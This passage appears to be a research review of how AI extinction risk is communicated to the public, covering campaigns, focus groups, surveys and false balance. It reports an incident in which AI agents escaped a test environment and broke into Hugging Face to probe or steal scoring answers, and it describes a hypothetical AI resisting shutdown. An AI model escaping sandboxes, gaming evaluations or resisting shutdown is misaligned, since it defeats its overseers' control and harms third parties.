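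Supporters of this approach hope that laws against present harms will also reduce the larger danger. If parents demand action on chatbots, a government might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for damage. These measures could also help with more capable systems. The post's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, whose death a coroner attributed partly to online content. The government has since extended the law to AI chatbots.

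This may not happen with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could stall at age limits or parental controls, and the post calls the overlap between the two kinds of regulation its least proven claim. Concern about jobs doesn't lead straight to political demands either. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

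One argument for stating the extinction risk openly is the size of the possible loss. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives. This is a reason for society to discuss the risk, and a campaign that never mentions it leaves the public out of that discussion. The argument doesn't show that a campaigner should open with the risk.

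Openness about extinction also affects which policies people will support. Someone who fears for their job may want a tax on robots, and someone who fears for their children may want age checks, but neither fear is much of a reason to stop companies building superintelligence. In Roniger's experiment, the most frightening article about catastrophe increased support for a pause the most. A campaign that wants only safety tests can probably leave extinction out, but a campaign for a ban would have trouble justifying it without mentioning extinction.

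Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk mainly about harms to children mislead people about their reasons. They would also give an easy reply to opponents such as Vice President Vance, who already question the motives of people who warn about AI. Campaigners can avoid this by choosing present harms they care about for their own sake and saying plainly that they fear worse.

Extinction may also score badly because many people have hardly heard the case for it. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". For about a decade, wealthy donors had paid mainly to persuade universities, think tanks and officials, and campaigners had only recently turned to social videos. The LessWrong post favours starting with other arguments when addressing the public, but it reports that ControlAI's three-person team used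 the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. The American message test also took place before the incidents and warnings of summer 2026, which may have made a loss of control easier to imagine.

The two sides disagree partly about which kind of harm to present first, and a message can include both. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a script that moves from present problems to catastrophic ones. The headline experiments give campaigners little reason to fear that the catastrophic harms would make people forget the present ones. Nobody seems to have compared such a script with the same material in reverse order.

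## Focus groups, dial tests and before-and-after surveys

An experiment can show that a warning failed to worry people, but it often can't show why. Suppose visitors who read the librarian's risks-only notice are no more worried than the control group. They may have believed the part about biological weapons and laughed at the part about extinction, or believed both and decided that nothing could be done. She could find out by asking eight of them in a focus group.

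In a focus group, a moderator shows a few people a message and has them discuss it in their own words, so they can raise objections that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. If one person in ten holds a particular objection, a randomly chosen group of eight has a 57% chance of including at least one person who holds it, and eight such groups together would almost certainly include more than one.

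The groups can't show how common the objection is, though. If half of a random sample of 36 people raised it, the share among the public could still be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, and researchers rarely pick focus group participants at random. People in a group also influence each other. Someone who found the notice convincing may keep quiet after a confident participant calls it silly.

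A dial test, which Narrative Strategies' *Bridging the Ideological Divide* calls "moment-to-moment" testing, adds a continuous measurement. Participants turn a dial or move a slider while they listen, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. If the average drops at the words "human extinction", the librarian knows which sentence to ask about. She still has to ask, since some people may have turned the dial down because they didn't believe the claim and others because they found the idea horrible.

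A dial test records people's reactions to a message, but it doesn't show whether the message changed their minds. It therefore can't support the promise by Engagious, a company that runs dial tests online, that clients can proceed "knowing that your message will work".

Slingshot Strategies tried to combine the depth of a focus group with the size of a poll in *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). In March and April 2026, the firm recorded 1,087 American adults answering open questions about AI aloud, then transcribed and sorted the answers. It could therefore count how many people raised a concern unprompted, but participants had no group discussion in which to challenge one another's concerns.

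### Making a catastrophe plausible

The focus groups most relevant to warnings about advanced AI are reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The company held two rounds of sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. The report doesn't name a client, give any dial scores or say how many groups and people took part. If the four audiences met separately in each round, there were at least eight groups, with perhaps 60 people in total.

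The script began with problems people already know, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. The last dangers it listed were people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI becoming a threat by itself. It proposed regulation only after this list, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

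In the first round, the argument for worrying about a catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of a real incident.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early reports, including one summarised in MF Strategies' *The Impact*, described this as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

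Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that the dangers described later in the script stopped sounding like fearmongering. The company had expected that starting with present problems would be enough to make people listen to warnings of catastrophe, but people also needed an example of actual harm.

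There is some reason to believe this explanation. The first groups had treated catastrophe as conjecture, and a real event directly counters that objection. Most people in the second round learned of the attack from the script, so earlier news coverage can't easily explain their reaction.

But the second script also differed from the first in other ways. It dropped the three executives, whom some conservatives may distrust, and it replaced the complaint that AI makes people "dumber" with the complaint that it is dehumanising. AI users had rejected the first complaint because they didn't think it applied to them. A better test would randomly assign people to hear the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither, with the rest of the script unchanged.

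The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that the films gave them a familiar reference point. The script worked somewhat like a refutational message, since it raised an objection and then answered it by citing the attack on Hugging Face. However, hardly anyone who rejected the 2023 extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' survey called the idea science fiction, so a speaker who brings up Hollywood may be answering an objection that few listeners would have made.

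The attack is good evidence that AI agents can get out of a test environment and do damage that nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that a future system could kill everyone. Such a system would have to be far more capable and resist every attempt to stop it. A listener could find the story frightening and still doubt that AI could cause human extinction.

In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In polls, too, support for safety standards is much more common than fear of extinction. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". In fear-appeal terms, she doubted that the remedy would work.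 The librarian could answer her by describing an agency that already enforces safety tests well, but not by making the danger sound worse.

### Benefits that listeners distrust

Engagious also tested a script that countered the case for safety rules by praising AI. Participants didn't believe its claims about rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

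A benefit that listeners don't believe does little to offset the risk described beside it. In the weighted-sum model, its score is near zero, so giving it more weight changes little. If the public reacted like these participants, campaigners would have less reason to fear that a sentence about medical progress would weaken their warning.

That conclusion depends on how good the optimistic script was. A company looking for a winning argument for safety rules has little reason to write the strongest case against them. Participants may also have heard the optimistic script after the warnings, which would have made them more sceptical of it. The librarian's cautious claim that AI "could find cures" may be easier to believe than a promise of ever faster progress.

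Even a credible benefit can make people suspicious of whoever offers it. In *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers*, Holzman interviewed Shaunna Thomas of the Guardrails Alliance, a campaign organisation allied with the Democrats. The Alliance ran focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September 2026. Thomas said participants were generally open to the idea that AI could improve their lives, but everyone was worried about the pace of development. Some brought up President Trump's proposal to pay communities that accept data centres. They described the money as a short-term incentive to accept a technology they didn't trust, and Thomas said people "don't want to be bribed".

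Cash for a data centre differs from a cure for cancer because the cash is offered in exchange for a town's consent. Thomas also has a stake in the result, since her organisation had sent its recommended messages to every Democratic office in Congress. Still, the groups raise the possibility that people judge a promised benefit partly by who stands to gain if they believe it. The experiments on benefits texts have hardly tested this.

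### Reassurance from a definition

While Engagious looked for ways to make loss of control believable, the FrameWorks Institute found a sentence that seemed to make it less believable. Some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over society. After reading that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data but isn't aware or conscious as humans are, they seemed reassured and began to talk about how people control AI.

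The institute counts this as a success because it wants the public to think about biased data and the companies that control AI, and it believes that fear of a takeover keeps people from doing so. For someone who thinks a takeover is a real danger, the same sentence works like a counterargument, although it looks like a neutral definition.

The definition is also a weak counterargument, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested a text that explains why. In the text, an advanced AI given the task of designing a nuclear power plant tries to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't then finish the design. It doesn't need a wish to live to do this. The librarian's warning could lose some of its effect if she opened with a definition like the institute's without adding such an explanation.

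The evidence for the reassuring effect comes mostly from interviews and group discussions. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, researchers held 50 short Zoom interviews in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024, asking people about AI before and after they read a text. In August 2023 they also ran six two-hour discussions of six people each. In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered again. Their answers moved in the direction the researchers wanted, but because everyone read a definition, the change may have come from some people thinking harder the second time.

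The institute's three randomised experiments had 7,867 participants in total, and none of the questions were about extinction or loss of control. The table separates the institute's advice from the evidence it gives.

| Advice to campaigners | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Say that AI "echoes" the biases of powerful people | Experiment: agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group |
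| Say that AI "amplifies" society's biases | Experiment: agreement that AI is unbiased was 4.0% lower |
| Describe the people involved at every stage | Experiment: agreement that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4% and 6.2% lower for two versions of the text |
| Say that AI isn't conscious | Pilot survey, discussions and interviews |
| Present AI as an issue of power | Interviews, in which people then suggested regulation and more transparency |

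The experimental results are better evidence than the conversations, but some of the results could be due to chance. The third experiment compared 14 messages with a control group. Even if the researchers had looked at only five outcomes, they would have made 70 comparisons, and three or four would be statistically significant by chance if no message had any effect. Each group had about 225 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.26 standard deviations. Most of the messages could have had smaller effects that the experiment missed.

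The researchers also measured support for regulation, but none of the charts they published to support their advice shows a change in it. Yet the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, claims that talking about power "increases support for regulation and oversight". Interviewees did propose regulation after reading about power, but people who have just read about a harm will usually suggest something when asked what to do.

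The toolkit advises campaigners not to present AI either as inevitable progress or as an independent force that threatens humanity. It replaces both stories with a third message about injustice, so this isn't balance in either of the two senses. The advice rests on research that ended in August 2024. Hearing that AI only finds patterns in data may be less reassuring to people who have since learned that AI agents broke into a company on their own.

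### Before and after a public talk

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied took place on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human goals. About 13 minutes of audience questions followed.

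Attendees estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies keep developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after and could be matched. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

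| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before.

In the AI Impacts poll, most people who changed their estimates after reading unanswered counterarguments lowered them. At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection, which made the conversation more like a refutational two-sided message, and estimates rose. O'Keefe's research would lead us to expect this difference. But nobody at Harvard heard the talk without the conversation, so we can't tell what the two-sided part contributed. Perhaps the talk raised the average by 10 points and the conversation then lowered it by almost 4, or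 perhaps each raised it by about 3. A third survey, between the talk and the conversation, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

The attendees had also chosen to come to an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it began, 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll from that year. The survey had no control group, and one of its two researchers was the speaker whose arguments it tested. The answers were anonymous, but some attendees may still have given higher numbers to be polite after a talk they had enjoyed.

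Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their estimates, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Newcomers had more to learn, which may explain why their views changed most. But the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, which could exaggerate the pattern. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might conclude that they had known little beforehand.

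Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. Ten experts are too few to test this well. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as people who knew a great deal, there would still be about a 1 in 12 chance that none of them moved up. The experts may have been no different from other well-informed attendees.

People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known only a little. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people felt less informed after reading a one-sided text about AI and energy. Hearing someone answer objections may make people feel that they have heard both sides. At Harvard, though, they heard one side answer a moderator's objections, with no opponent there to respond.

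### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

The Harvard survey at least asked the same question twice, whereas Wilson asked people only after they had read a text whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. He recruited 20 friends and relatives, plus 80 people through Prolific, and gave each person one of four short texts. They spent an average of about three minutes on the whole survey. 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

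These numbers are far higher than those from studies that measured opinion before and after. Only 33% of the Harvard audience moved to a higher range after an hour with Soares, and 20% of the people in the main AI Impacts poll raised their estimates after reading an argument. Part of the gap could be real, because a person can become more concerned without moving to a higher range. But for all of it to be real, most of Wilson's participants would have had to react more strongly to three minutes of reading than the Harvard audience did to a whole event.

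A more likely explanation is that people aren't good at reporting their own changes of mind. To answer accurately, they would have to remember how concerned they were before reading the text and compare that with how they feel now. Many will instead ask themselves whether the text seemed worrying, and answer yes. The question also makes it fairly obvious which answer the researcher hopes for, especially to his friends and relatives.

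The answer options made this worse. Participants could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so random answers would show greater concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3. Random answers would average 1.0 on that scale, compared with the 1.5 he found. Offering as many options for less concern as for more would have removed this particular bias.

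He describes the study as confirming that short texts can change public opinion, and cites an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate shift in concern. But Cohen's f measures how much the average answers differed between the four texts, not how much concern shifted overall. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same amount. With 25 people per text, chance alone would typically produce a value of about 0.18 even if the texts worked equally well. The effect size for regulation was 0.176.

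A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest averages for both questions. It includes an imagined debate in which one speaker argues for releasing a powerful new system and another answers each argument, so it is partly a refutational message. Wilson acknowledges that the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant. With groups of 25, a study can reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

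He could have learned more from the same 100 people by using half of them as a control group and asking everyone how concerned they were, without mentioning change. With 50 people in each group, he would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.56 standard deviations, which is slightly larger than the effect Palm and colleagues' risks article seems to have had.

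## Whether balanced information gives people a more accurate picture

After Soares's event, the Harvard audience put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 56.9% on average. When AI researchers answered much the same question in 2023, their average was 16.2%. The event persuaded people, but it made their beliefs less accurate if the researchers were about right and more accurate if Soares is right, in which case most AI researchers greatly underestimate the risk. The survey measured only how far people's views moved, so it can't show whether those views became more accurate.

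The two averages aren't fully comparable. The audience was self-selected and answered more than two years later, as Kestin and Soares point out. Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show who is right about AI.

### What a visitor could get right

Suppose the librarian wants her visitors to be better informed, whatever they conclude. She could test whether they know facts about AI, such as that engineers don't write out a chatbot's rules by hand. She could also test whether they know what experts think, such as that about half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. But nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction, so she can't mark visitors down for their conclusion.

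A visitor can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Someone who reads the risks-only notice may learn several true things but wrongly infer that all experts share its concern. Someone else may know exactly how divided researchers are and still side with the most worried few because she finds their reasons better. Siding with them doesn't make her misinformed about the debate, even if she turns out to be wrong about AI.

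A message can inform people without persuading them. In AI Impacts' poll, people who lowered their estimate after reading that experts might say 5% may have become both less worried and better informed about expert opinion.

### How far AI researchers disagree

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

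Researchers put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%. In the 2023 survey, the average was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The doubled median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more of them choose 10% or above.

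As in AI Impacts' poll of the public, a few very high answers pulled up the average. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median would be 5% and their average 16.2%, the same as in 2023. Neither number shows how widely researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the 2023 question ran from 0% to 70%. In the newer survey, which asked the question in three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

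News reports often leave this range out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says headlines about the 2023 survey were variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Researchers as a group don't hold that view, since many gave far lower or far higher numbers. The question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power.

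Many researchers are also hopeful. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The librarian's notice, which covers both benefits and risks, would describe their view fairly well.

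### Whether the researchers are a good benchmark

Only one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and those who worry about extinction may have been more willing to reply. If researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 34% instead of the reported 51%. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be 68%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may instead include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method.

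A more serious problem is that small changes in a question can produce very different answers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be fairly close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. Researchers who haven't worked out a consistent view of when AI will replace workers may not have estimated the chance of human extinction very carefully either.

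The definition of a catastrophe matters too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. That sounds much more alarming than AI Impacts' results, but the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

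Experts' views also vary by where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. AI Impacts probably surveyed too few people at those companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from.

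We also know little about how experts reacted to the summer of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October. Nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% preferred slower progress, 34% faster and 29% the current pace. The Cybernews sample has a margin of error of almost 10 points, so the difference doesn't show that opinion moved. In the same survey, 48.5% still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

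Expert surveys are a decent benchmark for whether people know what experts think, as long as people's answers are compared with the range of expert estimates. The surveys can't reliably show whether people have the right probability of extinction, because nobody can check the experts' estimates against past cases, and skill at building AI systems doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting their effects on society.

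### Where the public and experts differ

McClain and colleagues asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences.

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
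| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

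Experts and the public disagree most about the benefits of AI. The public may need to hear more about these benefits, but experts may also be too hopeful about a technology their income depends on. Experts know more than other people about what AI can do, but not necessarily about how employers will use it.

Some of the gap reflects the experts' gender balance. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the share of optimists would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

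Brauner and colleagues found a similar gap when they put their 71 statements about AI's future to 119 academic experts as well as to the German public. In their comparison, published in *AI & Society*, the experts on average thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did.

People who expect more harm from AI don't necessarily expect it to be more capable. Portfolio also reports on a panel that asks experts and the public for forecasts. The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's was 10%. Comparing forecasts like this one with what happens will eventually show which group was more accurate.

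The typical American in AI Impacts' informal poll seems to have roughly agreed with the typical researcher about the risk of extinction before reading any argument. The Americans' median estimate was 11% and their average was 24%, compared with the researchers' 10% and 18.3% in December 2024. The poll asked people to assume that very advanced AI would be developed, which should raise their estimates a little.

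The public does include more people who are nearly certain of disaster. In a Politico poll of about 2,100 Americans on 13–15 September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report. In 2023, only about one researcher in twenty put the chance of disaster above 70%. The questions and dates differ, but probably few of those 17% know how unusual their view is among researchers. They could learn this from a balanced message, though it might also make a campaign's strongest supporters less enthusiastic.

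### The answers people get from chatbots

Many people will ask a chatbot about the danger instead of reading a survey. In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The surveyed researchers' answers varied five times as much.

Someone who consults several chatbots could therefore conclude that the matter is nearly settled. But the chatbots' answers aren't independent, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which may include the surveys themselves. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

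The prompt may have made the models' answers look more definite than they would in conversation. It required a single best estimate, a range and a short explanation in a fixed format, whereas a person who asks an open question might get a summary of the disagreement. Newer models' answers agreed more closely with one another but also included higher upper limits for the risk. Those limits could inform a person if the chatbot mentioned them.

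The models' answers were even more consistent about the cause. Loss of control over AI was named as the most likely route to extinction in 88% of answers, and deliberate misuse in almost none. Yet about 70% of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The researchers were rating their concern about the next 30 years, not picking a cause of extinction, so both results could be sound. But a visitor who heard only the chatbot's answer would learn little about why researchers worry.

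### When equal space misleads

Reporters who give two sides equal space can make expert opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Researchers call this false balance. In an experiment published in 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned more than 300 people to read different articles about a link between vaccines and autism that medical research has rejected. People who read an article with claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

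One remedy is to state how many experts hold each view, but Derek Koehler found in 2016 that this isn't always enough. He showed people the numbers of experts who agreed and disagreed with various claims, and gave some of them a comment from an expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing claims that nearly all the experts accepted from claims that divided the experts. A pair of opposing comments looks much the same whether 95% of experts agree or 50% do.

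Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested a stronger remedy on 2,167 Americans in 2017. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Some read that 97% do, some read a petition's claim that more than 31,000 American scientists see no convincing evidence for it, and some read both.

| What people read | Approximate change in their estimate |
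|---|---|
| 97% of climate scientists agree | +20 points |
| The petition | −9 points |
| Both | No clear change |
| Both, with a warning that some groups try to mislead people | +6 points |
| Both, with that warning and specific faults of the petition | +13 points |

The misleading petition cancelled the effect of a true statement, even though the statement's effect on its own was about twice as large as the petition's. Explaining what was wrong with the petition, for instance that hardly any of the signatories had a background in climate science, preserved about two-thirds of the statement's effect. McGuire's work on inoculation predicts this result, and O'Keefe's work on refutational messages would also lead us to expect it.

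AI researchers have no consensus on risk comparable to the 97% agreement among climate scientists that humans are causing global warming. Whether equal space is fair depends on the claim in dispute. About half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more, so giving equal space to people above and below that figure represents researchers well. Giving equal space to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone would be misleading, because about three-quarters of researchers put even that broader risk below 25%. It would also misrepresent researchers to give half the space to the claim that there is no danger at all.

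Many debates pair people from opposite ends of opinion on AI risk, such as a speaker from MIRI and Yann LeCun. Audiences learn the strongest reasons on each side but hear nothing from the large group in between, who think a catastrophe is unlikely but still worth preventing.

A one-sided choice of experts can mislead people too, even when every expert is honest. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. A viewer who skips that explanation could easily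 mistake Irving's estimate for a typical one.

The librarian could improve her fourth notice, which gives an argument and a counterargument, by replacing "some researchers" and "others" with the survey's numbers. She could then ask visitors what share of researchers give at least a 10% chance. She would need only about 45 visitors per notice to detect an effect half as large as that of the 97% statement, which changed estimates by more than one standard deviation.

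### Admitting uncertainty

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether audiences lose trust in a speaker who admits how little experts know, in five experiments with 5,780 participants published in 2020. They gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone or with a statement of uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, while others said in words that the true figure might be higher or lower.

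People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A speaker can apparently give a numerical range, such as "between 3.9% and 4.1%", without losing much trust. One of the experiments took place on the BBC News website, so the result doesn't depend entirely on paid participants who know they are in a study.

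Estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0% to 70% because researchers disagree, whereas statisticians can calculate the range around an unemployment figure from the size of their sample. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on several kinds of uncertainty and found that error ranges had positive effects or none, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. The reassuring result from van der Bles may therefore not apply to the librarian's notice.

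Some loss of trust might be reasonable, though, because people should rely less on an estimate when the experts who produced it disagree this much. The risks article that Palm and colleagues tested lowered trust in science in general. That is harder to justify, because disagreement about future AI is no reason to doubt a vaccine. Researchers who test statements of uncertainty about AI could ask separately about trust in the estimate and trust in science.

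### Reading, discussing and questioning experts

In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, researchers survey a representative sample of the public and then give participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts with opposing views and answer the survey again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if people had time to inform themselves.

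Meta paid for a deliberative poll on generative AI in October 2023. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it, and 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities in each country thought AI had a positive effect and accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot.

Meta makes chatbots, so it had an interest in the results. Stanford's involvement gives some protection against slanted briefings, but participants can only deliberate about what is on the agenda. A poll about how chatbots should talk to people can't show what informed citizens would think about building superintelligence.

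Kahan's nanotechnology study suggests that balanced materials could push participants' views further apart. The best evidence against this is a deliberative poll on other subjects that Fishkin and his colleagues held near Dallas in 2019. They brought together 523 American voters to discuss issues such as immigration and health care, while a control group of 844 answered the same surveys without deliberating. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

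Kahan's participants read two short paragraphs alone, whereas Fishkin's spent a long weekend with people who disagreed with them. Either the discussion or the extra time and information may have brought their views closer together. The librarian could separate these explanations by inviting visitors to an evening about AI and randomly dividing those who accept. Half would read a balanced briefing alone, and the other half would read it and then question two researchers who disagree.
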